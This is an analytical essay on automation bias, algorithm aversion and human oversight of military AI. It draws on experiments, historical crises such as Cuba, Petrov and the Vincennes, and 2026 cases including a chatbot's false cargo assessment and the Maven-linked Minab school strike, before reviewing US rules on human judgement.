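### Trusting too much and too little

Automation bias means trusting a machine too much, and algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's output even when that output is more reliable than one's own judgement. An experiment can test for both if the researchers know the right answer and control whether the machine's advice is correct.

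| | Person follows the advice | Person rejects the advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advice is right | Correct use | Algorithm aversion |
| Advice is wrong | Automation bias | Correct rejection |

People are sometimes right to follow a machine. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of US Navy F/A-18 pilots, who keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because the flight computer is more reliable than even an elite pilot.

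Suppose the admiral identifies radar contacts correctly 77% of the time, the system does so 90% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. When they disagree about whether a contact is hostile, the chance that the system is right is

(0.90 × 0.23) / (0.90 × 0.23 + 0.10 × 0.77) = 0.73

She should follow the system when they disagree, although she will then be wrong about a quarter of the time. If the system is right only half the time overall, it will be right in only 23% of their disagreements, and she should keep her own answer.

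### Friend or enemy

The first large test in a military setting was a 2022 survey experiment with 9,000 adults, 1,000 from each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) taught participants to tell their own country's aircraft from an adversary's by a few visible features. After five practice rounds with feedback, each participant identified ten aircraft. They had 10 or 7 seconds for each, and some of the features were partly or fully hidden.

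In most rounds, participants then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was right, whether it came from a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and whether that adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested and trained.

When given AI advice, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers an estimated 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% among people with somewhat more knowledge and experience, and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn's explanation is that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about what AI can do. However, the rate counts changes of answer whether the advice was right or wrong, so a higher rate doesn't necessarily mean more automation bias. The estimate for people with the most knowledge and experience is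 also based on few participants, since only 25 got both quiz questions about AI fully right.

People's confidence in their own ability also affected how often they changed their answers after AI advice. Those who got every practice round right did so 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right. But the average participant got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely more than the 2.5 expected from guessing, so most people had little skill of their own to rely on instead of the advice.

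### Cadets and the public

In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point did the same task. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. It measured errors only in the easier rounds with AI advice, in which a careful look at the picture was enough to find the right answer.

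| | Cadets | Public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all these trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong advice when they received it (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rejected right advice, as a share of all these trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. The adjusted estimate accounts for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and trust in AI, so none of these seems to explain the whole difference.

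The last row probably overstates algorithm aversion, which it shows as by far the bigger problem. It seems to count every unchanged answer after right advice, even when the person had already answered correctly. The cadets' figure covers 516 trials. If the advice was right in half of them, or 258, the cadets left their answer unchanged in 229 of those. If they were as accurate as in practice, they had already been right in about 199 of the 258. That leaves about 59 trials in which they were wrong and the AI was right, and they accepted the correction in 29, or about half.

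By the same calculation, the cadets gave up a right answer for wrong advice in about 20 of 199 trials, or 10%. These figures are rough, and time pressure may have made the cadets less accurate than in practice, but they suggest that the cadets were fairly good at telling right advice from wrong. Even their refusal of some corrections may not have been algorithm aversion, because an adviser that is right half the time is less reliable than a cadet who is right 77% of the time.

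The cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when told the adviser was well tested and 4.6% when told it was not. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made almost no difference. The comparable members of the public hardly responded to the stated level of testing. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that the cadets' trust was better calibrated. The cadets responded sensibly to what they had been told, although in this experiment the adviser described as well tested was no more accurate than the other. A navy could face a similar problem if it tested a system thoroughly on routine patrols and then used it in a crisis unlike any of the tests.

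Military education may explain the cadets' better results, but this comparison can't establish that. The surveys were three years apart, and AI tools became much more common in between. Only 45% of the 529 invited cadets completed the survey, for a small amount of course credit, and these volunteers may have been unusually conscientious. The cadets were also mostly men, while the public sample was mostly women and came from nine countries. The cadets were much better at the task from the start, and five practice rounds measure skill too crudely to fully adjust for this difference.

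The experiment covered only errors of commission, in which someone acts on wrong advice. Automation bias can also cause errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the system gave no alert. At the reef, an officer might stop watching the southern ships because he assumes the system will report anything unusual.

### When nobody can check the picture

People deferred far more often in an experiment where they had to rely on memory. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants decided whether to fire a missile from a simulated drone. In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight images in quick succession, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall which symbol it had. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. Participants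 then answered again and decided whether to fire.

| | First experiment (135 people) | Second experiment (423 people) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Initial answers that were right | 72% | 65% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58% | 67% |
| Final answers that were right when the robot disagreed | 54% | 41% |

The robot had warned participants that it could make mistakes, but they never found out whether it had been right. On average, people in the second experiment rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. A machine that answered in a text box changed people's minds almost as often as a humanlike robot that spoke and gestured.

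These reversal rates count only disagreements, so they are best compared with the rough figure of 10% for cadets who gave up a right answer, and the gap is still very large. Holbrook and colleagues' participants were students and people recruited online, and soldiers might have deferred less. The researchers also point out that the task doesn't resemble real military procedures. But the chance to check the advice probably matters too. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, people also changed their answers about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds.

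An admiral judging southern intentions is more like the participants in the drone experiment in this respect. She can't look at the southern government's plans again to check whether the system has read them correctly, and she may have to give her next order before she finds out.

### Soldiers who preferred human intelligence

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), the largest experimental study with military personnel, found the opposite tendency. It tested people's decisions with a realistic replica of an AI system used in military targeting. Its two experiments involved 2,015 Israeli military personnel and found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, according to the abstract quoted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky, who ran the study with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants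 were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI system, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. The gap closed when participants received more detailed information.

Algorithm aversion means different things in the West Point and Israeli studies. The first tested whether people rejected correct advice, and the second tested whether they approved fewer strikes when the information came from an AI system rather than a person. Preferring the human source is a mistake only if the AI system is at least as reliable, and approval rates can't show whether it is. They also can't show whether more detailed information improves decisions, because that depends on whether people should approve the additional strikes. Shereshevsky stresses that his is a single study with clear limitations.

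Distrust of AI can also either raise or lower the risk of escalation. A sceptical captain may prevent a war by rejecting a mistaken recommendation to fire on a southern ship, but could start one by dismissing a correct report that the ship's radar is only tracking a fishing boat.

### Two advisers and a late result

In each of these tasks, people make decisions that don't affect one another, whereas in a crisis each decision changes the situation in which the next one is made. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, came closer to a crisis with a naval game. They analysed the play of 26 people, who each commanded a carrier group with five aircraft in six games of up to seven minutes. Every minute, one AI adviser recommended how many aircraft to use for defence and another recommended how many to use for attack. The player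 then had 30 seconds to decide.

The defence adviser tended to send several aircraft at once, as soon as the enemy arrived. Players generally scored higher if they sent defenders later and more gradually. The timing of attacks affected scores less, but after a bad game, players who had attacked early often switched to attacking late, even when they kept the same approach to defence.

Large losses also made players' strategies more defensive overall, although the players often needed to take more risk. This result is less certain, because the difference between players' reactions to losses and gains was statistically significant only for the most extreme scores.

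At the reef, one system might recommend where to station ships and another when to warn southern captains by radio. If the standoff gets worse over a week, the admiral sees only the combined result of both sets of recommendations. She might stop the warnings when the problem was that her ships were too close. Sterman's players made a similar mistake when they blamed customers for swings that came largely from their own orders.

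The game can't show that the AI advisers caused the misplaced corrections. Every player had both advisers and learned the final result only at the end, so there was no comparison group without AI advice or with faster feedback. Parakh and Feigh inferred what players blamed from the changes they made, and did not analyse the questionnaires in which players explained their thinking. They judged play against the strategy that had worked best in these games, which may not be the best possible. The enemy aircraft followed fixed rules, so players did not have to judge an opponent's fear or ambition.

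### Do the remedies work?

A common proposal is to make people answer before they see the AI's advice, so that they have to think for themselves. Holbrook and colleagues suggest giving people time to deliberate before the advice appears, or providing it only on request. They cite an experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues in which people planned healthy meals with the help of AI, and measures that made them think more analytically reduced their excessive trust in it.

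However, participants in the aircraft and drone experiments had to answer before seeing the advice. In the drone experiments, they still reversed most of their answers when the robot disagreed, so answering first clearly wasn't enough to stop this. The experiments don't show whether it helped, because no group saw the advice first. Having officers answer first would at least give a navy a record of how often a system changes their minds and whether the changes are for the better.

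Explanations have mixed results. The additional information in the Israeli study made people more willing to accept AI recommendations, which is undesirable for those who already trust a system too much. Parakh and Feigh cite earlier studies in which explanations led users to overestimate what a system could do.

A more accurate system can lead people to check its output less carefully. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. Suppose an old system makes ten mistakes in a hundred reports, and a wary officer catches nine of them. A new system makes only two, but the officer has stopped checking and catches neither. Two mistakes now get through instead of one, even though the new system makes fewer.

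Kahn argues that armed forces are well placed to manage such problems because they can test systems thoroughly and train everyone who uses them. The West Point results fit this argument but can't confirm it. A better test would be to give the training to a randomly chosen half of a class of cadets before the aircraft task.

### A question with no answer key

In these experiments, an aircraft is either friendly or hostile, the researchers know which, and the task ends when the participant answers. Judging how a rival will react differs on both counts. When the admiral has to decide, nobody knows how the southern government would respond to a second frigate, and her decision doesn't end the matter, because the south will respond to it.

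A single outcome can't prove her system's 20% estimate right or wrong, and she never sees the result of the option she rejects. Advice of this kind therefore doesn't fit in the two-by-two table. The experiments can show whether people catch a machine's factual mistakes, but not whether they would notice a bad estimate of escalation risk.

Studies of more strategic decisions have not yet filled this gap. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about what affects their trust in AI for strategic decisions, but their answers may not match what they would do with actual advice. *Devil on the Shoulder* (2026), a conference paper, argues that AI advice may push nuclear decision-makers towards aggression, partly by speeding up decisions to use force. Payne's nuclear crisis games used AI models on both sides and did not directly test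 how people respond to AI advice, as Computer Weekly points out.

Researchers could give some wargame teams an AI adviser that exaggerates the rival's hostility and others one that understates it, and then compare what the teams do. This would show how much biased advice can change decisions. They could also have officers forecast real disputes before and after seeing an AI's estimate, and compare the Brier scores. Both designs would have the usual limits of wargames and forecasting studies.

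## Case reports from real crises

People in a real crisis face the dangers that wargame players only imagine, and they learn at least some of the consequences of their decisions. But case reports have no comparison group, so they can't show what would have happened if people had decided differently. The known cases are also a poor sample, because historians rarely hear of an alarm that an officer dismissed within two minutes. They mostly write about disasters and narrow escapes, so their accounts can't show how often human checks succeed.

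Case reports can show how a particular check worked or failed, and whether the mistake was about a fact or about how the other side would react. A northern officer who mistakes a fishing boat for a warship is wrong about a fact, which a colleague with better binoculars could correct. But if she misjudges how the south will respond to a warning shot, her colleagues can't look up the right answer.

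### Reading a rival's intentions

The political scientist Ole Holsti and his colleagues at Stanford analysed what European leaders wrote in the weeks before the First World War. In *The 1914 Case* (1965), Holsti measured leaders' stress by how much hostility they saw in other countries. As stress rose, they wrote more about time pressure and thought more about the next few days than about the longer term. They also came to see their own actions as forced and their opponents' actions as free choices. If both sides believe this, each will wait for the other to turn back.

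In *Perception and Action in the 1914 Crisis* (1968), Holsti, Robert North and Richard Brody then compared these perceptions with what each side had done. Germany and Austria-Hungary tended to see more hostility in their opponents' actions than was there, while Russia, France and Britain tended to see less. However, some of the stress was reasonable, because the shortage of time that leaders wrote about was real. Austria-Hungary had given Serbia 48 hours to answer an ultimatum. Diplomatic messages also show what their writers wanted others to believe, which may differ from what they thought.

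One leader did change his mind. On 28 July, Emperor Wilhelm II of Germany read Serbia's conciliatory reply and wrote that it removed every reason for war. He wanted Austria-Hungary to occupy Belgrade and stop there, but this came too late, because Austria-Hungary declared war the same day. Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg also weakened the proposal when he passed it on that evening, by telling his ambassador to avoid giving the impression that Germany wanted to hold its ally back.

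The first misjudgement of the Cuban missile crisis came a month before it began. On 19 September 1962, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union was unlikely to base nuclear missiles in Cuba, when the first missiles had already arrived. The agencies reasoned partly that basing missiles there would break with Soviet practice. They were relying on a base rate from very few cases, which did not include the nuclear missiles the Soviet Union had briefly kept in East Germany in 1959.

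Sherman Kent, who oversaw the estimate, argued in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964) that his analysts had understood Soviet interests correctly and that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had misjudged how the United States would react. His argument has some merit, since Khrushchev had to withdraw the missiles. But a forecaster who assumes that rivals won't make mistakes will fail to predict any crisis that starts with a rival's mistake.

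During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy's advisers believed that Cuba held about 10,000 Soviet troops. There were about 42,000, with close to a hundred short-range nuclear weapons that the Americans didn't know about. Some advisers favoured an invasion. Even if they had understood Khrushchev's intentions perfectly, they could still have badly underestimated the risk, because they were wrong about what weapons his troops had.

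On 27 October, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane without Moscow's approval. Some of Kennedy's advisers thought the Soviet leadership was deliberately escalating. They had agreed days earlier to bomb the missile site responsible if a U-2 was shot down, but Kennedy put off the strike. This check on escalation worked because he had kept the final decision for himself and could wait another day, and it didn't require him to know who had given the order to fire.

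On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine, B-59, to the surface. The ships' crews didn't know that it carried a nuclear torpedo, and its captain was out of contact with Moscow. By some accounts he ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo, and Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer aboard, talked him out of it. Witnesses disagree about how close he came to firing. Three other submarines were on the same mission without Arkhipov, so his presence on B-59 was partly luck.

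Holsti, Brody and North also studied the Cuban crisis with the methods they used for 1914. They found that both governments read each other's moves fairly accurately and responded to restraint with restraint. The comparison does not show that accurate perception prevented war, because the two crises differed in many other ways, including the number of governments involved and the existence of nuclear weapons.

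In November 1983, NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83, and the Soviet Union put some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. Leonard Perroots, the general in charge of intelligence for the US Air Force in Europe, noticed the activity and advised against raising the American alert in response.

Historians still dispute how alarmed Moscow was. In May 1984, American intelligence analysts concluded that Soviet leaders didn't see a genuine danger of imminent war. In 1990, a presidential advisory board concluded that the United States might have put relations on a hair trigger without realising it. Simon Miles found little sign in archives from the former Eastern bloc that Soviet leaders expected an attack (*The War Scare That Wasn't*, 2020). A memo by Perroots that the State Department published in 2021 describes Soviet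 air units preparing to use nuclear weapons. Miles and Perroots could both be right, because armed forces can prepare for an attack that their political leaders don't expect.

If Miles is right, a higher American alert might have passed without serious consequences. If the advisory board is right, Perroots may have stopped a spiral, but he gave his advice without knowing about the Soviet fears, and the board itself credited his instinct rather than informed guidance.

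### Deciding whether an attack is real

On 26 September 1983, six weeks before Able Archer, a Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the warning centre, reported the warning as a false alarm. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered it. In *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, Keating (2026) suggests that people who call for a human in the loop have someone like Petrov in mind.

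Petrov answered a factual question, whether missiles were in the air, partly by thinking about the rival's intentions. He reasoned that the United States would hardly start a nuclear war with five missiles. He also knew that the warning system was new, and ground radar showed nothing.

A calculation with invented figures shows why doubt was reasonable. Suppose the chance of an American attack on any given night was 1 in 100,000, and the chance of a false alarm was 1 in 1,000. Even if the satellites never missed a real attack, an alarm was 100 times more likely to be false than real. If only one attack in ten would begin with so few missiles, the alarm was 1,000 times more likely to be false. But relations were very bad that month because the Soviet Union had just shot down a South Korean airliner, and a much higher chance of attack would lower these ratios. Petrov later said he had been about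 50-50 on whether the alarm was real.

Petrov may have played a smaller part in preventing a war than is commonly believed. Pavel Podvig, who studies Russian nuclear forces, has argued that Soviet commanders would not have launched missiles on a satellite warning alone. If so, Petrov was one of several checks, and the people after him would also have had the radar evidence.

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's military also used. The crew mistook it for an F-14 fighter coming to attack them.

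Popular accounts sometimes blame the Aegis air-defence system on the USS Vincennes for the ship's shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. The Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the system's recordings with what the crew had reported at the time.

| | Aegis recordings | Crew's reports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Altitude at the end | About 12,000 feet, climbing | About 7,800 feet, descending |
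| Speed | About 380 knots | About 450 knots |
| Identification signal | Civilian | Military, of a kind linked to F-14s |

The Aegis system had collected the right data, but the crew had misread or misreported them. The inquiry suggested that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of the data may have played a major role. An operator may also have left his equipment trained on the airport after the Airbus took off, and so picked up a signal from a military aircraft on the ground. Aegis had also changed the airliner's track number and given the old one to a different aircraft, and later analysts proposed that someone who asked about the old number could have received the wrong plane's altitude.

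If this explanation is right, the design deserves more of the blame. The inquiry itself also found a design weakness. The large displays didn't show altitude, so the officers looking at them couldn't see that the aircraft was climbing. Even a perfectly accurate system can mislead people if they have to work out the most important fact during a battle.

The captain, Will Rogers, had less than four minutes between learning of a possible threat and firing. He acknowledged an officer's warning that the aircraft might be a civilian airliner. The aircraft didn't answer the crew's radio calls, which seemed to confirm that it was hostile, but many of the calls went out on a military frequency that an airliner couldn't receive. Waiting also looked dangerous, because Iraqi missiles had killed 37 sailors the year before on USS Stark, which hadn't defended itself.

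Officers on a nearby frigate, USS Sides, judged that the same aircraft was no threat. They weren't in the gun battle, which may have made it easier to think clearly. Nobody had set up a way for their judgement to stop the first ship from firing.

The aftermath also went against the spiral model's prediction. About two weeks later, Iran accepted a ceasefire in its war with Iraq. Some historians think that Iranian leaders believed the attack was deliberate and feared that the United States was about to join the war against them. If so, they misread an accident as a threat, and the mistake pushed them towards peace. But Iran had other strong reasons to stop fighting, including recent defeats.

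### A forecast that events never tested

In autumn 2022, Ukrainian forces threatened to trap about 30,000 Russian troops around the city of Kherson. According to Bob Woodward's *War* (2024), American intelligence put the chance that Russia would use a tactical nuclear weapon at 50% if Ukraine surrounded those troops. Russia withdrew them across the Dnipro river that November before they were surrounded, so nobody can check whether the estimate was accurate.

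Even an encirclement wouldn't have settled the matter, because a 50% forecast gets the same Brier score whatever happens.

The warning may also have changed the outcome. American officials called their Russian counterparts, and the CIA director warned the head of Russia's foreign intelligence service in person. China's leader spoke publicly against the use of nuclear weapons. Vladimir Putin's restraint is consistent both with the view that these warnings deterred him and with the view that he was bluffing. The figure comes from a journalist's sources, and the public can't check how the agencies worded it or how confident they were in it.

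In this case, no human check clearly succeeded or failed. The estimate was itself a human judgement about a reaction. The people who received it had no better information to test it against, so they could only treat the danger as serious and try to reduce it.

### A Chinese ship and a chatbot

In spring 2026, during the American war with Iran, an alarming intelligence report circulated in the US military about a Chinese ship in the Middle East that was supposedly carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode on CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

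*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) summarises how a chatbot's mistake nearly led U.S. forces to board a Chinese ship. An analyst at Special Operations Command gave the chatbot intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst used AI again to write this up in the usual format of an intelligence report. Armed personnel were preparing to board, and aircraft were already in the air, when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and called off the operation.

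The check worked, though very late, because someone went back to the evidence instead of judging the report by how it looked. It isn't known why they did. If the US military always re-examines the evidence before boarding a foreign ship, the safeguard worked as intended, but if one official happened to be suspicious, the outcome depended on luck, as it may have with Arkhipov on B-59.

Keating calls the episode an apparent textbook case of automation bias. That description fits the analyst, who seems to have accepted the chatbot's answer, better than the report's readers, who may not have known that AI was involved. They had a document in a familiar format from a colleague, and an officer who doesn't know she is reading a machine's output can't be suitably sceptical of it. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad analysts failed to question their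 sources long before AI, but that AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see where the data came from.

CNN's account relies on four anonymous sources, and only two of them described the preparations for boarding. CNN couldn't establish what the ship was carrying. According to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), the network also didn't specify the ship's destination. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's request for comment.

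The mistake about the cargo was an error of fact, but one source's remark that the report "almost started a war" is a forecast of how China would have reacted to the boarding. The closest earlier case suggests a milder reaction. In 1993 the United States wrongly accused a Chinese ship, the Yinhe, of taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. After a standoff of several weeks, inspectors searched the ship in a Saudi port and found none. China protested angrily but did not use force. However, China was much weaker then and had agreed to the inspection, so the case is only loosely comparable to an armed boarding in 2026.

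The published accounts don't show whether anyone estimated China's reaction before the aircraft took off. The officials would have needed such an estimate even if the chatbot had been right about the cargo.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the number of dead at 156, including 120 children, while Iranian state media reported 182. The United States hasn't formally accepted responsibility. But *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (Cohen) reports that within a week, the military's own initial reviews pointed to an American strike.

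The building had once been part of a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Satellite images reviewed by The New York Times (2026) showed a sports field painted on the asphalt and walls painted blue and pink. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation into why the target data was never updated. Together with Cohen's sources, these reports identify five points where someone could have caught the error.

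| Chance to catch the error | What happened | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A fence separated the school from the base between 2013 and 2016 | The military's target data still labelled it as a military site | The New York Times |
| An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 | The analyst's software had no link to the official target database | The Decoder |
| The military reviewed the building several times | Nobody updated the database | The Decoder |
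| Databases carried warnings that target intelligence was badly out of date | Senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency" | Cohen |
| Commanders could order an optional check of the intelligence | It is unclear whether they did | The Decoder |

Some details remain uncertain. Newser, citing the Washington Post, reports that the military had categorised the building as a factory and may have confused it with a nearby arms depot. Either way, the people who approved the target relied on a false description that a recent photograph could have corrected.

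American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds, and 13,000 within a month. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review each target at that pace. But much of the checking could have been done earlier. If comparing a target with a recent satellite image takes half an hour, checking 1,000 targets takes 500 hours, or about eight working days for eight people. The school had been visible from space for years, whereas Rogers had less than four minutes to identify a moving aircraft.

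### What Maven did, and who was checking

The Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence and helps officers choose targets, supported almost all of the first 13,500 American strikes, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026). Anthropic's Claude model was also in use. Lyngaas reports in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that such tools sifted data and flagged potential targets for commanders.

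Maven's part in the Minab strike is less certain. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited former officials and people familiar with the campaign, who said humans had made the mistake. In October, Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026). Both accounts may be true. Maven could have recommended the school because people had failed to correct an outdated label, and an officer could then have approved the strike.

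In September, American media reported that Pentagon investigators blamed flawed intelligence, old images and overreliance on AI for a US strike on an Iranian primary school. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, had expected Palantir's Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information, according to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of the American reports. Palantir replied that it wasn't responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in it. If that is right, some staff were relying on a check that didn't exist, which looks like an error of omission.

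It doesn't fully explain the strike, because Cohen's sources describe real warnings that senior commanders chose to bypass. Some people may have missed a warning they expected to see, while others saw one and went ahead. The Pentagon's findings could clarify this, but O'Connor reports that they were still unpublished on 26 November.

Central Command, the Pentagon and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven. According to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which relays a Bloomberg report, the system can now reassess the underlying intelligence, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. The military also uses more public information and has tightened its rules for rechecking planned targets before a strike. Maven still can't correct the official databases by itself.

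The changes should help officers who wrongly thought that Maven was already checking for old data. They will do less to stop commanders from bypassing warnings, and too many flags could make bypassing more common. If Maven flagged 200 of 1,000 targets and five of the 200 were really civilian buildings, only one flag in 40 would be correct, and officers in a hurry might stop reading them. The military hasn't published how many errors the new checks catch or how many false alarms they raise.

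Cohen's sources say that Central Command restricted access to investigators' interviews with the service members involved, even though commanders who were still ordering strikes could have learned from them. As of early July, nobody had ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. An American official told Cohen that the separate investigation replaced that review. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that checking the answer afterwards matters more than whether a person or a machine made the decision.

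### Hitting the target and misjudging the response

The Minab strike was an error of fact, and better data could have prevented it. The wider war raised the other question of how Iran would respond to strikes that hit their intended targets. The first day's attacks killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. By July, the head of Central Command had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted. Yet O'Connor reports that in late November Iran, now led by Khamenei's son, was still attacking American forces in the region and the few oil tankers that risked passing through the Strait of Hormuz.

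Feldstein argues that systems like Maven find targets quickly but don't determine whether more and faster strikes lead to strategic success, and that leaders confused fast targeting with success. A person who checked every target perfectly would have spared the school but would not have corrected this larger misjudgement. Still, the war is a single case, and nobody knows whether Iran would have given in sooner if the United States had struck fewer targets or struck more slowly.

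## What the evidence implies for human oversight

Current rules on military AI do more to stop an attack on the wrong target than to stop a government misjudging how a rival will respond to an attack on the right one. Most require a person to make the decision or stay in control of it, but few specify what that person must be able to judge.

### What the rules ask for

The main American rule, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), requires weapons to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. It doesn't require a person to approve every shot. An article in War on the Rocks points out that the directive bans no type of autonomous weapon. It argues that the phrase "in the loop" wrongly suggests constant human supervision, and that what matters is a person's judgement before the weapon goes into action.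 Pentagon officials still use the phrase, and one told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

The directive is more specific about what operators need to know. They must understand how a system works and its limits, and its display must show its status and make clear how to switch functions on and off. The directive discusses rivals mainly as opponents who may try to trick or defeat the weapon. An operator could meet all these requirements without any idea how the rival's government would respond to an attack.

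The directive also applies only to weapon systems. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue in *AI Decision Support Systems* that this leaves out software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action. Such software narrows the options before a person sees them, but they write that policymakers have paid it little attention because policymakers assume that whoever makes the final decision is still exercising judgement. The chatbot that misread a Chinese ship's cargo in 2026 would probably fall outside the directive, since it was not part of a weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes closing the gap by treating the whole chain that leads to a strike as a weapon system.

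The directive may be about to change. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and review it every year. That deadline passed in early September, but no revised text seemed to be public by early December. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego asked the defence secretary how the new version would prevent friendly fire caused by decision-support systems' recommendations. Gallego (2026) also asked about harm to civilians and the loss of access to allies' bases, but not about how a rival might respond to a strike.

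The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a Senate bill (Coons and Reed, 2026), would go further by sorting weapons and other AI systems into two "levels of human judgment". Despite their name, the levels mostly reflect how much harm a system could do if it failed to work as designed. That is different from the risk that a system works as designed and recommends a lawful strike that starts a war. The bill's effect on decision-support software is unclear, because it covers "artificial intelligence capabilities" but exempts systems that are not weapon systems.

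A Senate committee put much of this bill into its draft of the annual defence act. The draft would require that people can supervise and stop a system, and that records are kept of the data and logic behind each choice of target (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). It would also create a store of information on failures and near-misses, which could ease the shortage of past cases to learn from. But NOTUS reports that the text doesn't set out what human judgement would look like. The House version leaves more to the Pentagon, and Liang wrote in the summer that it was uncertain whether the Senate's rules would pass.

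Commitments on nuclear weapons are clearer but narrower. In November 2024, President Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Breaking Defense (2025) reports that France and the United Kingdom have made similar statements. The Senate draft would forbid using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, but not for choosing nuclear targets. A president could honour all of these commitments and still rely on an AI system's estimate that the other side was about to attack.

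Other international commitments use similarly broad language. The Cove, an Australian Army website, quotes NATO's principle of "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and a British standard of "context-appropriate human involvement". The head of the UN's disarmament research institute said in Beijing that countries broadly agree on keeping human control over the use of force, but that a global convention is unrealistic for now, the South China Morning Post reports. The United States and China declined to join a declaration on responsible military AI at a summit in A Coruña, Spain, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. In May 2026, however, their leaders agreed to start talks between the two governments on AI, according to CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026).

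### Two questions about one ship

Suppose one of 1,000 merchant ships bound for the south is carrying parts for nuclear weapons, and the northern navy uses an AI system to look for it. The system flags 95% of ships that carry such parts and wrongly flags 2% of those that don't. On average, the results would be as follows.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Carrying the parts (1 ship) | 0.95 | 0.05 |
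| Not carrying them (999 ships) | 19.98 | 979.02 |

The system flags about 21 ships, so the chance that any one of them is carrying the parts is about 4.5% (0.95 / 20.93). An officer who has heard only that the system catches 95% of ships carrying the parts could easily think the chance was 95%.

The chance that a flagged ship is carrying the parts depends heavily on which ships the navy screens. If analysts screened only ships they already suspected, and one in ten of those carried the parts, 84% of flagged ships would be carrying them. The officer therefore needs to know why the ship was screened, which an alert may not include.

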